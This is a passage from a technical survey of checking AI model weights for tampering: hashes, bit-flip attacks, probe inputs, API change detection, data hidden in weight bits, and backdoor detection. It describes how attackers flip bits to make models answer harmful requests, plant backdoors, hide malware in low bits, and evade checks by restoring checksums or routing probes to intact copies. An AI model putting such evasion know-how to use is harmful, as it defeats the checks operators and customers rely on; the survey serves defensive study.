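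ModelShield stores its hashes in ordinary memory beside the weights. Guo and colleagues defend this by pointing out that a Rowhammer attack flips the memory cells in one row in only one direction, while changing a hash to match altered weights would almost certainly require flips in both. However, an intruder who can write to memory normally can recompute the hash and overwrite the old one. A keyed code prevents this as long as the intruder can't read the secret key needed to compute it.

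Lattice hashing, one of the methods Gan and Ghodsi tested for combining the blocks' codes, gives the same combined code whatever the order of the blocks, so swapping two blocks would go unnoticed. Gan and Ghodsi therefore hash each block together with its position number.

An attacker can also target the program that does the comparison. Chen, Yuan and colleagues (*BITSHIELD*, 2025) studied image classifiers compiled into standalone programs, where the model's instructions and the checking instructions share the same part of memory. Across 13 such programs, an average of 2.88% of the instruction bits could each reduce accuracy to the level of guessing if flipped. A single flip could also make a program skip its checksum comparison.

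BitShield makes the check depend on the program's instructions being intact. When the operator builds the program, BitShield uses a checksum of the correct instructions to scramble some of the numbers in the check. While the program runs, BitShield recomputes the checksum and uses it to unscramble the numbers. If anyone has altered the instructions, the checksum will be wrong, the numbers will come out wrong, and the check will probably raise an alarm.

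To check the weights, BitShield uses a range check on the model's behavior instead of a hash. It calculates how strongly the last layer's weights would have to be adjusted to turn the model's answer into a uniform guess, and raises an alarm if the total falls outside a range recorded from the training data. Like other range checks, it misses tampering that keeps the total within the range. In simulated attacks, BitShield stopped every attack on the instructions but only 92.52% of attacks on the weights. When attackers could avoid up to 90% of the weight bits most likely to trigger the alarm, about 15% of their attacks succeeded. BitShield added an average of 2.47% to the running time and raised no false alarms on ordinary test images. *ObfusBFA* (Yan, Qiu and Zhang, 2025) says that BitShield does not work on quantized models because it needs gradients that such models cannot provide.

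### Changes between the check and the calculation

A weight can change after it passes a check but before the model uses it. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* identifies copying between the CPU and the GPU as one point where this can happen, because the copy that reaches the GPU may not match the one the CPU hashed.

RADAR narrows the gap between check and use by checking weights as they enter the processor's cache, so the model calculates with the copy just checked. ModelShield checks after the calculation but before the user receives the result, when a weight that was wrong during the calculation will normally still be wrong. Guo and colleagues argue that a Rowhammer attacker couldn't restore the weight in time, because the same cell does not flip back. A program with ordinary write access could restore it before the check.

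### What hardware attestation measures

A remote customer may also want evidence that the checking program itself is genuine, and hardware attestation can provide some. As a machine loads its firmware and software at startup, a security chip hashes them and signs the hashes with a key that never leaves the chip. The customer verifies the signature and compares the hashes with the expected ones.

Such a report normally describes software, and it covers the weights only if the attested software also hashes them and includes the result. Even then, the signed report describes the weights only as they were when hashed, so it does not reveal a bit that flips later. *SILK* makes the same point about authentication at load time. Attestation is therefore most useful for confirming that the right checking program is running, and that program then has to repeat its checks. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity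 Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* adds that existing proposals for signing models on the GPU do not attest the calculation itself.

In *Michscan* (2025), Paul and Zuzak reviewed the protections that Amazon, Microsoft and Google offer for models in their clouds, such as signed models and access controls. They found that these protections focus on the time before the model runs. Their method is for small devices whose owners cannot read the weights. It measures the device's power consumption, which varies with the numbers the processor handles, and compares it with a recording made when the model was known to be intact. On a microcontroller running four small models, five measurements were enough to detect every altered model in 1,600 test cases, with no false alarms. Using the method in the cloud would require power sensors that customers do not have.

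### Telling a random fault from tampering

A mismatch shows that the bits have changed, but not why. The operator should first rule out a harmless cause, that someone installed a new version of the model without updating the codes. If not, the operator should save a copy of the altered block before repairing anything, compare it with the verified file, and list the bits that differ. If the file on disk contains the same change, either the damage happened before loading or someone had access to both copies.

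The positions of the changed bits are good evidence of whether the changes were deliberate. Random faults are no more likely to hit important bits than others, while attackers who choose which bits to flip in an 8-bit model nearly always flip the top bit of a weight. If each of an integer's eight bits is equally likely to flip, the chance that ten random flips all hit top bits is (1/8)¹⁰, or about one in a billion. For three flips it is 1 in 512, which is suspicious but much weaker evidence. Defective hardware can also damage the same bit position repeatedly, so the operator should check whether the errors share a memory row or return at the same address after reloading.

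The amount of damage matters as well. Li and colleagues cite a test in which 100 random flips lowered an image classifier's accuracy by less than 1%. Liu and Chen flipped bits at random in four language models at a very high rate, about 15.7 million flips per trial in Qwen2.5-7B. Perplexity rose above 100, which they counted as a failure, in 3.4% of 1,000 trials for Qwen2.5-7B and in 0.1% or 0.2% for the other three models. Yan and colleagues found similar tolerance in program code. When they reversed each of 154,554 conditional jumps in a mathematics library, only 85 reversals lowered an image classifier's accuracy and 148 caused crashes or endless waits.

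A few bit flips that ruin a model therefore suggest tampering, but a single damaging flip does not prove it. Liu and Chen traced some of their random failures to individual bits. One flip raised the perplexity of OPT-125M, a small language model, from 25 to about 2,480.

Memory error logs can help show how a weight was changed. If several of its bits have changed and the logs show no rise in corrected errors, a program may have used an ordinary instruction to overwrite it, and the operator should find out which programs had write access.

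### Finding and repairing the damage

An operator who has a code for every 1 MiB block knows which block to replace and can reload it from the verified file. Without such codes, the operator has to search for the changed weights or reload the whole model. *BitFlipScope* (Karamat, Saif and Chamon, 2025) notes two obstacles to reloading: storage and networks may be slow, and saved copies may be damaged or split into pieces.

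BitFlipScope has one method for operators who have a clean copy of the model and another for those who don't. With a clean copy, it gives the same inputs to the clean and suspect models and compares their intermediate results after each transformer block, one of the repeated units that make up a language model. It looks for the first block where the results differ by more than the small numerical variations between clean runs. It then narrows the search to one part of that block, hashes the weight arrays there, and compares individual weights only in arrays whose hashes differ. For a model with 16 transformer blocks, this required about 17 million comparisons instead of 1.9 billion. Restoring the damaged array from the clean copy brought back full accuracy in every test.

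Without a clean copy, BitFlipScope makes use of the way a transformer block adds its result to its input:

hᵢ₊₁ = hᵢ + α Fᵢ(hᵢ)

Here hᵢ is the input to block i, Fᵢ is the block's calculation, and α is normally 1. The program varies α between 0.6 and 1.4 for one block at a time and measures the model's errors on questions with known answers. Raising α for a damaged block makes the errors much worse, and lowering it reduces them. The same changes have little effect in an undamaged block.

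After finding the damaged block, the program switches off its contribution. In Llama 3.2 3B, one flip had reduced accuracy from 61% to 3.2%, and this repair raised it to 51%. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy fell from 69% to 3.9% and recovered to 56%. Karamat and colleagues tested four damaged blocks in each model and chose very harmful flips. A change that altered only a few answers would produce a much weaker signal, so the method is better suited to a model that has visibly broken down.

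RADAR's repair, which sets whole groups of weights to zero, is also a stopgap. At the high error rate in Liu and Chen's test, about one group of 512 weights in seven had a flipped top bit. Zeroing these groups made every protected model fail in all 1,000 trials, while the unprotected models failed in at most 3.4% of trials.

Lu, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Repair Brain Damage*, build the information needed for repair into the weights. In one layer of a network that reads handwritten digits, they made the last row of weights equal to minus the sum of the other 255 rows. The layer's outputs, before any later steps, should then add up to zero, and any other total reveals an error in the weights or the arithmetic. To repair the weights, the program looks for the smallest set of corrections that satisfies this rule and 500 others. This worked with up to 210 errors among about 200,000 weights.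 A tamperer could pass the zero-sum test by raising one weight and lowering another in the same column by the same amount. The researchers tested the method only on small image classifiers with random errors.

### Limiting the damage in advance

Operators can also make individual weights less critical, for example by moving the vulnerable bits. ObfusBFA inserts dummy operations that shift the bits' addresses, so flips aimed at particular bits hit effectively random ones instead.

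Rotated Robustness changes the weights themselves. An error of ΔW in a weight changes the output by x·ΔW, where x is the activation the weight multiplies, so the same error does more harm when the activation is large. In each of three language models, Liu and Chen examined one bit whose flip caused a collapse. All three bits belonged to weights that multiply activations among the largest 0.3% in their layer.

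The method spreads these large activations over many positions. It multiplies the activations X by a matrix Q and the weights W by its transpose Qᵀ:

XW = (XQ)(QᵀW)

Q is orthogonal, so QQᵀ is the identity and the layer computes the same function apart from rounding. One step turns the pair of activations (a, 0) into (a/√2, a/√2). After 12 such steps, one activation is spread over 4,096 positions, each with 1/64 of the original size. An activation of 9.44 in Llama-2-7B then contributes about 0.15 to each position.

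Without protection, between 2 and 18 chosen bit flips pushed the perplexity of eight language models above 100. With rotation, six of them stayed below 100 through an attack of 100 flips, and the other two lasted for 79 and 99 flips. Reproducing the three single-bit failures required between 1,906 and 12,197 bit changes, though a different attack might need fewer. An attacker who knew RADAR's key and groups could reproduce the same failures with two flips, using the second to restore the checksum.

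Rotation added 5% to 14% to the time needed to process a prompt and 0.5% to 10% to the time needed to generate a token. It does not protect scale factors, word embeddings or normalization parameters, which an attacker could target instead. It also does not detect attacks, so the operator still needs integrity checks, with new codes computed from the rotated weights.

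## Testing the model with fixed inputs

An operator can also check a model by running it on a few fixed inputs, called probe inputs or probes. The operator records the outputs while the model is known to be sound, then later runs the same inputs again and compares the results. This tests the weights, the arithmetic circuits and the software together, whereas stored codes for memory blocks cover only the weights.

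An operator who runs the model can read its internal numbers and compare them bit for bit. A customer of a remote service usually sees only the answer, so the test misses any tampering too small to change it.

### How an in-range change reaches the output

Suppose a weight changes from 0.02 to 0.32 in a layer whose weights span −0.5 to 0.5. If the weight multiplies an activation of 0.5, one of the layer's outputs rises by 0.15. The next layer uses that output in thousands of sums, so nearly all its results change slightly. After a few more layers, almost every number in the calculation is different. The change shows up even though the new weight is within the layer's range, and rearranged weights show up in the same way.

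Rounding can erase very small changes. Flipping the lowest fraction bit of the BF16 weight 0.0195 changes it by 0.00012. If the activation is 1 and the sum lies between 1 and 2, neighboring BF16 values are 0.0078 apart, or 64 times the change, so the rounded sum changes only about once in 64 cases. Each token in the probe brings different activations and therefore another chance. If 200 tokens gave independent chances, the probability that at least one sum changes would be

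1 − (63/64)²⁰⁰ ≈ 96%

With 10 tokens it would be 15%. Rounding in later layers can still remove the difference, so these figures only roughly explain why longer probes catch more.

### LM-Fix

Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues (2025), in *LM-Fix*, apply this idea to language models.

1. The program runs a fixed text through the intact model to generate one token. It stores a reference for the last layer's output, taken before the model picks the token.
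2. After the model has answered a user's prompt, the program runs the fixed text again.
3. If the last layer's output matches the reference exactly, the program releases the answer.
4. If it doesn't match, the program repairs the model and answers the prompt again.

Tahmasivand and colleagues tested ten models with 1 to 30 billion weights by flipping one random bit at a time, 500,000 times per model. Results for five of the models show how detection depends on probe length.

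| Model and number format | Detected, 1 token | Detected, 10 tokens | Detected, 200 tokens | Detected, 1,000 tokens | Extra time, 200 tokens | Extra time, 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, FP32 | 47.6% | 84.4% | 96.6% | 98.9% | 7.7% | 28.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, FP8 | 8.05% | 68.4% | 97.1% | 99.2% | 2.2% | 8.9% |
| Phi 4 mini, INT8 | 34.8% | 96.7% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 1.4% | 4.5% |
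| Llama 3.1 8B, BF16 | 18.9% | 69.1% | 93.6% | 98.1% | 4.0% | 17.0% |
| Llama 2 13B, FP16 | 24.3% | 67.0% | 91.1% | 97.7% | 1.0% | 3.5% |

With 200 tokens, detection ranged from 91.1% to 99.8% across the ten models and took 1.0% to 7.7% extra time. The paper's abstract gives "more than 94%", but five of the ten models fell short of that. Detection approached 100% when several bits flipped at once.

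The figure for extra time is based on replies of up to 200 tokens. The probe takes just as long after a reply of 20 tokens, so the extra time relative to the reply could be about ten times as high, although Tahmasivand and colleagues call 200 tokens the worst case. An operator can save time by running the probe every few minutes instead of after every prompt, but may then release some wrong answers before the next check.

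Most of the random bit flips that LM-Fix missed were in the lowest bits of the weights, and they had no meaningful effect on perplexity.

A fixed input tests only part of a language model's embedding table, so the table needs separate protection, such as a hash. In Llama 3.1 8B, this table has one row of weights for each of the 128,256 tokens, and the model reads only the rows for tokens in the input. A probe of 1,000 tokens leaves at least 127,256 rows unread, or about 6.5% of the model's weights, and changes to those rows cannot affect the result. LM-Fix missed only 1.9% of flips with a probe of that length, so the experiment must have placed few flips in the table.

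Tahmasivand and colleagues also tested two targeted attacks, PrisonBreak and an earlier one from their own group. Both flip bits to make a model answer harmful requests that it would normally refuse. On Llama 3.2 3B, LM-Fix detected both attacks every time, whether they flipped 5, 10, 20 or 25 bits. Neither attack is designed to evade a probe. To do so, an attacker would have to keep every bit of the last layer's output unchanged, which is probably much harder than passing a range check.

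### Repairing the weights from stored results

When the outputs differ, LM-Fix first clears the processor's cache and repeats the probe, in case the error was only in the cache. If the mismatch remains, it compares each layer's output with a stored reference to find the damaged layers. Within a layer, the positions of the wrong outputs show which columns of the weight matrix contain errors. LM-Fix then rotates the matrix by 90 degrees and repeats the test to find the rows. The damaged weights must lie where these rows and columns cross.

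To restore them, the program solves linear equations. It treats the bits of each weight as a whole number, which avoids rounding. Suppose two weights have the bit patterns 5 and 7. While they are intact, the program multiplies them by the test inputs (1, 2) and (1, 3) and stores the results, 19 and 26. If both weights are later damaged, it solves

a + 2b = 19
a + 3b = 26

and recovers a = 5 and b = 7 exactly. With more test inputs, the program can restore up to 50 weights per layer. The stored results take up 1.9% to 5% as much memory as the model, and the repair was more than 100 times as fast as reloading everything. An intruder who could overwrite the stored results could make the program "restore" the wrong weights, so they need the same protection as stored hashes.

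### When an unchanged model gives different numbers

Exact comparison works only if an intact model always produces the same numbers. Computers round as they add, so the order of the additions can affect the total. For example, BF16 numbers just above 256 are 2 apart, so adding 1 to 256 gives 256 after rounding, and adding another 1 gives 256 again. Adding the two ones together first gives a total of 258. GPUs usually add in a more precise format, which reduces the differences but does not eliminate them.

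The order depends partly on the hardware. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, explain that serving software uses different multiplication routines on different GPUs. The same model, prompt and software can therefore produce different text on two machines, even when the model always picks the most likely token. The variation also depends on the number format. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size, and found nearly identical results in FP32 but substantial variation in BF16.

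The order also depends on other users' activity. A server processes requests in batches, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the batch size affects the way a GPU divides up its sums. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that a calculation can be repeatable for a given batch and still give a user varying results, because the user's request is processed in a different batch each time. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab, quoted in a September 2025 post by the programmer Simon Willison, considers changing server load the main reason that online models give inconsistent results. According to the same excerpt, the problem also affects models running on other kinds of processor.

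An operator can avoid most of this by always running the probe with the same batch size, GPU type and software. Each type of GPU then needs its own reference, and a software upgrade may require new ones. Another solution is to fix the order of additions. Cooper and colleagues did this for the linear layers, which multiply activations by weights, and got identical bits on three generations of NVIDIA GPUs. LMSYS offers routines that give the same result for any batch size.

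Without such controls, the operator has to allow a tolerance. Running the intact model repeatedly under normal conditions shows how much its outputs vary, and the alarm limit has to be above that variation. Changes with effects below the limit will then pass, as they did in Liu and Tsai's test of converted files. The test would still catch a change as damaging as zeroing the critical weight in Llama-7B.

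### Probes for image classifiers

Customers who have uploaded a model to a cloud service may see only the label it gives to each image. In *Sensitive-Sample Fingerprinting of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), He, Zhang and Lee craft images whose labels are likely to change if someone alters the weights. They measure an image's sensitivity as

S(x) = Σᵢ ‖∂fᵢ(W, x)/∂W‖²

Here fᵢ is the network's i-th output for image x, and W is the set of weights of interest, which in the paper's tests are those of the last layer. S is large when small changes to these weights change the outputs a lot. A program starts from an ordinary photo and adjusts its pixels to increase S, while keeping the picture similar enough to the original that a dishonest provider would not notice the change.

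Testing with one such image missed a backdoor in a face-recognition network 5.93% of the time. The miss rate fell to 0.22% with two images and almost zero with three. A compressed model was harder to detect, with a miss rate of 48.93% for one image and 0.04% for eight. To lower the miss rate for the backdoor to one in 10,000, the customer would need 3 crafted images or 38 ordinary ones. The figure of 38 implies that the altered network changed the labels of about a fifth of ordinary photos, so this backdoor was not especially stealthy.

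He et al. guarantee that the method raises no false alarms, reasoning that an unchanged network always gives the same label to the same image. The guarantee does not hold on a service where batches and hardware vary, because that variation causes small rounding differences. Images that respond strongly to small weight changes are also likely to respond to these differences.

*TamperNN* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compared several ways of choosing probes for networks that classify handwritten digits. The networks were altered by fine-tuning (brief further training), compression and other methods that lowered accuracy by about one percentage point or less. Fewer than 2% of ordinary test images changed label. Images crafted to lie near a decision boundary, where the network scores two labels almost equally, changed label far more often, with 86% changing in one case.

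Even images of random black and white pixels revealed tampering better than real digits did. Adding a backdoor to a network changed the label it gave to 45.6% of the random images, compared with 5.24% of the digits. Someone who alters a network tries to preserve its accuracy on real images but has no reason to preserve its output on noise.

The probes all missed very small changes that a hash would have detected. When Le Merrer and Trédan set only the smallest weights in one network to zero, its accuracy on 10,000 test images stayed at 98.49%. When they raised the cutoff slightly, so that more weights became zero, the accuracy changed, but none of their 100 probes changed label.

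Later designs use more sensitive points on the boundary. *Intersecting-Boundary-Sensitive Fingerprinting for Tampering Detection of DNN Models* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2024) uses points where several labels are nearly tied. *SDBF* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2025) also selects for places where the boundary is steep, so that the outputs respond strongly to a small change. It compares detection rates on ImageNet, a large collection of photos, using a single probe.

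| Change to the network | Sensitive samples (2019) | Intersecting boundaries (2024) | Steep boundaries (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 35.4% | 88.7% | 91.4% |
| Unlearning (removing learned data) | 43.1% | 89.2% | 93.9% |
| Backdoor | 67.1% | 91.2% | 93.3% |
| Pruning (removing weights) | 72.2% | 93.3% | 95.4% |
| Quantization | 81.2% | 91.3% | 94.7% |
| Bit flips | 91.2% | 93.9% | 94.2% |

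All three methods detected the bit flips about equally well because the flips left the network unable to classify anything properly. The methods differed most on fine-tuning of the last layer, a much subtler change. The 2019 method detected 67.1% of backdoors here but about 94% in its designers' own tests, which used a different network and attack. These figures are therefore a poor guide to how well any of the methods would work on other networks or against other attacks.

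### Probes for language models

A language model normally picks each token at random from its calculated probabilities, so a different answer does not prove that anyone changed the model. *RESF* (Hu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses prompts for which the output is highly sensitive to weight changes but the intact model's first token is nearly certain. The customer sends each prompt up to 100 times. The test raises an alarm if an unexpected token appears too soon or if the mix of tokens doesn't fit the recorded probabilities. It allows for a different temperature, the setting that controls how random the choice is.

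In one experiment, researchers planted backdoors in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, by training it on data containing poisoned examples. A single prompt detected the change 89.40% of the time when the training could adjust all the weights, but only 42.25% of the time when it adjusted just a small add-on to them. With five prompts, the detection rate rose above 99.9% in both cases, and the false alarm rate fell from 1.52% to 0.54%. The test must combine the evidence in some way other than raising the alarm when any one prompt detects a change, because extra prompts would then cause extra false alarms.

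Preparing the prompts requires access to the weights and a lot of computation. Making 100 prompts for a model with 7 billion weights took about 8 hours on two GPUs.

### Noticing silent changes in commercial services

Customers of commercial services often have no access to the weights. Some services do report log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigned to the likeliest tokens. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send a prompt consisting of the letter "x" and ask for a single token in reply. They repeat this several times in each of two periods and average each token's log probability. The difference between the periods is

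S = (1/n) Σᵢ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the two averages for token i, and n is the number of tokens. To find out whether S is unusually large, a program shuffles all the replies into two random groups many times and counts how often the groups differ by at least as much. The harmless variation is present in the shuffled groups too, so the test takes it into account.

This method detected a single step of fine-tuning in tests on open models. Hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for a method that compares longer answers. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints, each a particular model from a particular provider, for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with publicly available weights. Two providers declined to share details and two did not reply, so it is unclear how many of the 37 were changes to the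 weights. In one case, the probabilities stayed the same and only the text of the tokens changed, which suggests a change to the tokenizer.

Only 23% of the endpoints they could reach reported log probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, need only the answers. They search for prompts where two tokens are almost exactly tied for first place and set the temperature as low as possible. At temperature T, the ratio between the probabilities of two tokens with scores z₁ and z₂ is

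p₁/p₂ = exp((z₁ − z₂)/T)

If a prompt gives the top two tokens equal scores, each token appears half the time. If a change to the weights then raises one score by 0.05, that token's share rises to only 51% at a temperature of 1, but to 99% at 0.01. Rounding makes exact ties fairly common, though they should otherwise be rare. Variation between batches helps reveal them by making the answer switch back and forth. The researchers found at least one prompt with such a tie for 78% of 131 endpoints.

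They record 50 answers to each of five prompts and later collect three new answers per prompt. With so few new answers, all three can be the same token by chance. If two tokens are equally likely, this happens 2 × (1/2)³ = 25% of the time, even when the model hasn't changed. They therefore average over the prompts and, when monitoring real services, count a change only if the difference lasts at least four days. They found eight changes among 53 endpoints in 23 days. The provider Together AI's public changelog confirmed one, in which requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights began going to a different model with 14 billion.

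These tests respond to any systematic change, including new instructions that the provider adds to every prompt. In 2025, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic affected up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 and went unnoticed for weeks. A probe might reveal a bug in the surrounding software, which a check of the weight file would miss. An alarm shows only that something has changed, and the customer usually needs the provider's help to find the cause.

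### How many probes are enough

Picking probes at random works like picking memory blocks at random. If a change to the weights alters the answer to a share p of all possible probes, the chance that at least one of s independent probes reveals it is

1 − (1 − p)ˢ

| Share of probes whose answer changes | Example | Probes needed for 99% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 45.6% | Random pixels, digit network with a backdoor | 8 |
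| 5.24% | Ordinary digits, same network | 86 |
| 0.01% | | 46,050 |

Le Merrer and Trédan use this formula, which assumes that each probe has an independent chance of detecting a change. Ten nearly identical probes are only slightly more likely to detect a change than one, and a fixed set that misses a change once will normally miss it every time.

A backdoor with a rare trigger can make p almost zero. Suppose the trigger is a particular sequence of three tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, and the model otherwise answers exactly as before. A random text of 200 tokens has 198 places where the sequence could start, so the probability that it contains the trigger is about 198/10¹⁵, or 2 × 10⁻¹³. The customer would need about 23 trillion such probes for a 99% chance of detection. The backdoors in the experiments above were easier to find because planting them also changed answers to inputs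 without the trigger. A more careful tamperer may avoid changing those answers, and researchers have proved that some backdoors are practically impossible to find by querying the model.

Operators who can read the network's internal values can detect more tampering, because altered weights usually change some of those values even when the answer stays the same. However, He and colleagues point out that if a neuron is inactive for a given input, small changes to the weights connected to it do not affect the output. A backdoor that uses only neurons the probes leave inactive could pass even an exact comparison. To reduce this risk, they choose probes one at a time, always adding the image that activates the most neurons not yet covered.

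Checking live inputs can also catch changes that affect only a few cases. Khan, Smith and Kulkarni (2026), in *WIP*, studied face-recognition networks altered to misidentify a few selected people but work normally for everyone else. Fixed photos of other people would not reveal the alteration. Because the attack changes only the last layer, the researchers compared that layer's result for each pair of faces with the result implied by an earlier layer. This detected over 95% of the affected pairs at a target false alarm rate of 0.1%. It would not help if the tamperer had also changed the earlier layers.

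### Probes that become known

A dishonest provider who recognizes a probe can answer it with an intact copy of the model and send all other requests to the altered one. RESF's prompts are easy to recognize because they look like gibberish. Their average perplexity is 5,729, compared with about 22 for ordinary text of the same length. Hu and colleagues reduced the average to 32 by scattering pieces of each prompt through normal sentences. The single letter "x" sent every hour is also easy to recognize, and a provider could store the old answer and keep returning it.

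An attacker could also train the altered network to give the recorded answers. In a test by He and colleagues, the attacker knew the method but not the customer's images, and trained the altered network on similar ones. The miss rate with one probe fell from 12.26% to 4.82%, because the extra training moved the network further from the original. An attacker who had the actual images could train on those instead, so the customer has to keep them secret.

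The provider can record every probe the customer sends. A customer with a copy of the weights can prepare many probes and use each only once or twice. Without the weights, a customer can look for new prompts with tied tokens only while the service is still running the original model.

Providers can also unintentionally make testing more expensive. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output for GPT-4.1 requests sent through the gateway OpenRouter. This blocked the one-token probes on OpenRouter, but they still worked on OpenAI's own service.

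## Examining weights when there is no trusted copy

Someone who downloads a model from an unknown publisher may have no trusted copy to compare it with. A valid signature would show only that the file came from that publisher, and nobody trustworthy has recorded how the model should respond to a probe. The person has to judge from the weights alone whether they look like the result of honest training. Researchers have looked for signs of tampering in the lowest bits of the weights, in the spread of their values, and in patterns that a classifier can learn from hundreds of clean and backdoored models.

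### Data hidden in the lowest bits

The lowest bits of a weight have so little effect on its value that they can store something else. An FP32 weight has 23 fraction bits. Overwriting the lowest 16 leaves seven, as many as a BF16 weight has, and changes the weight by less than 0.8%. Someone could hide a malicious program or a stolen document in those bits, a technique called steganography, and the network would work much as before.

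In *On the Steganographic Capacity of Selected Learning Models*, Agrawal, Jou and colleagues (2023) measured how much data can be hidden in a model's weights. They trained ten models to sort 15,356 malicious programs into ten families. Then they overwrote the lowest bits of the weights with text from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, one more bit at a time, until accuracy fell by 1%. They could overwrite 19 to 27 of each weight's 32 bits before that happened. The highest figure, 27, was for a support vector machine, which isn't a neural network. The highest for a neural network was 25, for the InceptionV3 weights that the researchers had retrained for this task. In the network's other 21.8 million weights, which came from earlier training on photographs, they could overwrite only 14 bits per weight.

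*Steganographic Capacity of Deep Learning Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports room for 24 bits per weight in a transformer with 176 million weights, or 527 MB of hidden data in a 703 MB model. The paper gives the total as 3.92 GB, which is larger than the whole model and appears to count bits instead of bytes. Language models in BF16 have less room per weight, but one bit in each of 8 billion weights is still 1 GB.

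A detector looks for hidden data by comparing the statistics of the bits at each position with those of trained weights. Plain English text is easy to detect because the first of every eight bits is 0 in the usual encoding, while the lowest bits of trained FP32 weights are nearly random. Compressed or encrypted data also looks random, so it stands out only in higher positions, where the bits of trained weights are less evenly balanced. If the weights follow a normal distribution, the top fraction bit is 0 in about 58% of them, because small values are more common than large ones. Replacing those bits with random data would lower that share to 50%.

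The imbalance roughly halves with each lower bit, as the share falls from 58% to 54%, then 52%, and so on. In a 4,096-by-4,096 layer, the sampling error of the share is 0.5/4,096, or 0.012 percentage points. By the tenth fraction bit, the imbalance is about 0.017 points, too small to tell reliably from chance. Random-looking data in the lowest 14 bits would therefore pass, and those bits can hold 29 MB in that layer.

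More elaborate detectors can also fail. *MEASER* (2025) reports that an existing detector missed the hidden data in tests on language models. It adds that calculating the detector's many measurements for billions of weights would take too much computation to be practical.

### Destroying hidden data without finding it

An operator can usually erase such data, without knowing whether it is there, by converting the weights to a lower-precision format. For example, quantization with a scale factor of 0.001 turns a weight of 0.0203 into the integer 20. Overwriting the weight's lowest 16 bits would change it by at most 0.00012, so the integer would still be 20, and the converted file would contain nothing those bits held. Converting FP32 to BF16 also discards the lowest 16 bits, apart from their effect on rounding.

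Setting the lowest bits of each weight to zero erases anything stored in them, and can do so with little loss of accuracy. In *Energy Considerations for Large Pretrained Neural Networks*, Mei and Stamp (2025) did this to nine networks that sort photos into 1,000 categories, while studying ways to save electricity. They could clear between 18 and 24 bits of each 32-bit weight before accuracy fell by more than about one percentage point.

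Another method reorders the neurons without changing what the network computes, which scrambles any message that depends on the order of the weights. *Permutation-Based Stegomalware in Large Language Models* (2026) extends this to all of a language model's parameters, whereas the best earlier method reached less than two thirds.

Some hidden data survives conversion. *(A)iSpy* (2026) describes hiding a short record of the training settings, which remained readable after conversion to BF16, after 200 steps of further training, and after the removal of up to half the weights. The researchers recovered it without error in all 104 attempts, on models with 82 million to 7 billion weights. Overwriting the low bits with random values is not a reliable remedy either. In *MEASER*'s tests, overwriting enough bits to remove the data made the model much worse.

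Hidden data does nothing until a program extracts it. According to *Permutation-Based Stegomalware in Large Language Models*, this would typically happen while software loads the model, for instance through pickle, a file format that can contain program code. Operators can block that route by accepting only formats that hold plain numbers and by refusing to run code packaged with the weights. These precautions protect them even from hidden data that no detector would find.

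### Unusual spreads of values

Tampering can also shift the values of the weights as a group, and ownership watermarks show how someone might conceal such a shift. A watermark is a secret pattern that a developer puts into the weights to prove later that a copied model is theirs. Early designs added a training goal that made certain secret combinations of weights positive or negative, one combination for each bit of the mark. This also widened the spread of the weights, which made the watermark detectable. Later designs trained the network against a detector so that the marked weights matched the distribution of unmarked ones.

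Suppose a layer's weights have a standard deviation of 0.02 and a watermark adds independent changes with a standard deviation of 0.005. The new standard deviation is

√(0.02² + 0.005²) ≈ 0.0206

which is 3% wider. In a layer of 16.8 million normally distributed weights, the sampling error of the standard deviation is only about 0.02% of its value, so anyone who knew the original spread would notice at once. A checker without a trusted copy doesn't know it, and ordinary choices in training can easily change the spread by more than 3%.

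Li, Li and colleagues (2024) found this kind of variation in a related test in *Purified and Unified Steganographic Network*. They built a network that removes noise from photos but hides or recovers secret images when given the right key. For comparison, they trained two clean networks that differed only in weight decay, a training setting that pulls weights toward zero. They measured the earth mover's distance between each pair of networks, which is the least shifting needed to turn one histogram into the other. The network with the hidden functions was close to one of the clean networks, and no farther from the other than the clean ones were from each other. Flagging it on this evidence would have meant flagging a clean network too. Three networks are too few to give a hit rate (the share of bad models flagged) or a false alarm rate.

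A narrower test looks for one odd row in the last layer of a classifier, which has a row of weights for each possible answer. Some backdoors make the network give the same answer to any input that carries the trigger. To accept such varied inputs, the row for that answer tends to accumulate unusually large positive weights. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, describe a check that adds up each row and applies Dixon's Q test for outliers:

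Q = (distance from the suspect value to its nearest neighbor) / (range of all values)

If nine row sums lie between 1.0 and 1.4 and the tenth is 2.6, Q is 1.2/1.6, or 0.75. The usual 5% threshold for ten values is about 0.47, so the test flags the model. The test can work on a single model, but natural variation between rows differs by architecture and training data, so the developers recommend setting the threshold from many known examples. The row sums also offer little evidence of a backdoor that affects only certain inputs or has no single target answer.

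### Classifiers trained on clean and backdoored models

A checker who doesn't know what a backdoor looks like in the weights can try to learn it from examples. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran the largest effort of this kind, a program called TrojAI that began work in 2020. In a typical round, the test team trained clean and backdoored networks for one kind of task. Research teams received some of these networks, labeled clean or backdoored, built detectors, and submitted the detectors for testing on networks the teams had never seen.

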